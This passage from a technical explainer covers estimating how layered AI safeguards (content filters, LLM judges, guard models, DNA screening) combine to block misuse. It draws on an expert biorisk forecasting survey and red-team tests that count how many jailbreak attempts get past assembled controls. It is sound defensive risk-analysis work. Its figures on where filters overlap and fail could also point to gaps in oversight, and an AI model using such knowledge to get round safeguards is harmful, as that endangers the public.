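The two results may be enough for a decision. Suppose a threat would cause $10 million of losses a year without the filters, leaving a residual risk of $0.8 million to $2 million with them. However much the filters overlap, a company that tolerates $2.5 million can go ahead, and one that tolerates $0.5 million needs better controls. Only a company whose limit is between the two results, such as $1 million, needs to find out how much the filters overlap.

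With many controls, the limits can be too far apart to help. Five controls that each let through 20% have a joint pass rate of 0.03% by multiplication and 20% by the maximum rule.

The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, an early attempt to calculate the risk of nuclear power plants, took the geometric mean of the two limits (the square root of their product) as a compromise where it couldn't quantify the dependence. For filters A and B, this gives √(8% × 20%) ≈ 12.6%, which is above the lower limit by the same factor as it is below the upper one. For two controls that each fail 1% of the time, it gives 0.1%, close to the beta-factor result.

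The compromise, a geometric mean, produces a single number without adding any information. For Yang's tests, it would give a joint miss rate of 3.4% for the two judges and 3.8% for the rules paired with one judge. The measured rates were 5.2% and 1.3%, so the geometric mean was too low for the pair that overlapped and too high for the pair that didn't, and it ranked the pairs in the wrong order.

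### Asking experts about the whole set

Experts can also estimate the risk with all the controls in place, so the modeller doesn't need a rule for combining the controls' effects. The largest example on AI is a Forecasting Research Institute survey, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). The respondents were 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records in forecasting tournaments. According to TIME, the survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025.

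The participants estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then revised it for thirteen hypothetical levels of AI capability. The median expert gave a baseline of 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. The generalists gave similar answers.

To estimate the effect of safeguards, the survey used another hypothetical, in which AI enables half of all non-experts to make living influenza virus. The median expert put the risk at 1.25%, falling to 0.4% with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the model safeguards require leading models to keep their weights private and have protection against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions). The screening rule requires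 companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA to check both their customers and what they order.

The 0.4% should therefore be compared with the 1.25%, not with the better-known 1.5%. AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the baseline in this scenario, and with both measures in place only 0.1 points remain, or about 11% of the added risk, if the measures leave the baseline unchanged. Screening would probably lower the baseline, because it also affects people who don't use AI.

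The summary's text gives only a combined result for the two measures, so readers can't tell how much the experts thought they overlapped. Forecasts for each measure alone would show this. If the measures are equally strong and their effects multiply, each would let through about 32% of the added risk (0.32 × 0.32 ≈ 0.11), so the experts should put the total at about 0.6% with either measure alone. If the maximum rule holds, the stronger measure alone should bring the total down to 0.4%. There is reason to expect a result between these two, because the measures act on different steps (one limits access to advice, the other access to materials), but a well-organised group might be better at getting around both.

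A survey for a simulation should ask for four numbers: the risk with neither control, with only the first, with only the second, and with both. If an expert answers 10%, 2%, 4% and 1.4%, the pass rates are 20% for the first control, 40% for the second and 14% for both together, and the modeller can calculate the overlap the expert assumes.

Such answers are still opinions about events that have never happened, and these participants misjudged some things that could be checked. Most of them expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030, but tests in April 2025 found that OpenAI's o3 model already did. A later forecast overestimated how much AI would help novices in a randomised trial, where they tried to complete three core laboratory tasks with or without language models. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* reports that the median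 forecaster expected 27% of those with AI to complete all three tasks, but only 5.2% did. For those without AI, the forecast was 12% and the result was 6.6%. People who misjudge one step that badly may also misjudge how two safeguards work together.

### Testing the assembled system

If the system already exists, testers can attack it with all its controls switched on and count how many attempts get through, as Alotaibi and Ahmed did. The simulation then treats the whole set as one control. If 6 of 300 attempts succeed, the modeller can represent the pass rate by a Beta distribution with parameters 7 (successes plus one) and 295 (failures plus one). Its mean is 2.3%, the same as under Laplace's rule, and 90% of its draws fall between about 1.1% and 3.9%. Each run of the simulation uses one pass rate drawn from this distribution.

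Testing a strong combination of controls takes a very large number of attempts. If none of n attempts succeeds, the true pass rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. After 1,000 failed attempts, for example, it could still be 0.3%. The two controls in the beta-factor example would jointly let through 0.01% of attempts without a common cause and 0.11% with one. Ruling out the higher figure would take about 2,800 attempts without a success.

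To estimate what would happen if the developer removed or replaced one control, testers also need to record every control's result on every attempt, even those another control has already stopped.

The result applies only to attacks like those in the test. The guard model's pass rates, for example, differed greatly between Alotaibi and Ahmed's two attacks. For attacks nobody has tried yet, the modeller still needs one of the other methods.

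| Situation | Method | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known cause, such as skill, affects several stages | Common parent node | Probabilities for each level of the cause | Leaves out causes that nobody listed |
| Inputs move together for unclear reasons | Copula | A distribution for each input, and their correlations | Data can rarely show which copula fits the extremes |
| The result of one stage changes the odds at the next | Markov chain | Probabilities of moving between states | Remembers only the current state |
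| One event could disable several strong controls | Beta-factor model | Records or tests of joint failures | Attackers can make the common cause more frequent |
| Engineers need to decide which controls they may multiply | Layer of protection conditions | Design documents and test records | Doesn't reveal shared blind spots |
| Only separate pass rates are available | Both limits | The pass rate of each control | The range is very wide with many controls |
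| Nobody can test the controls yet | Expert estimate of the whole set | Estimates for each control alone and for all together | Experts may be wrong in the same way |
| The system exists and testers can attack it | Test of the assembled system | Many realistic attempts of each kind | Can't measure very low pass rates or untried attacks |
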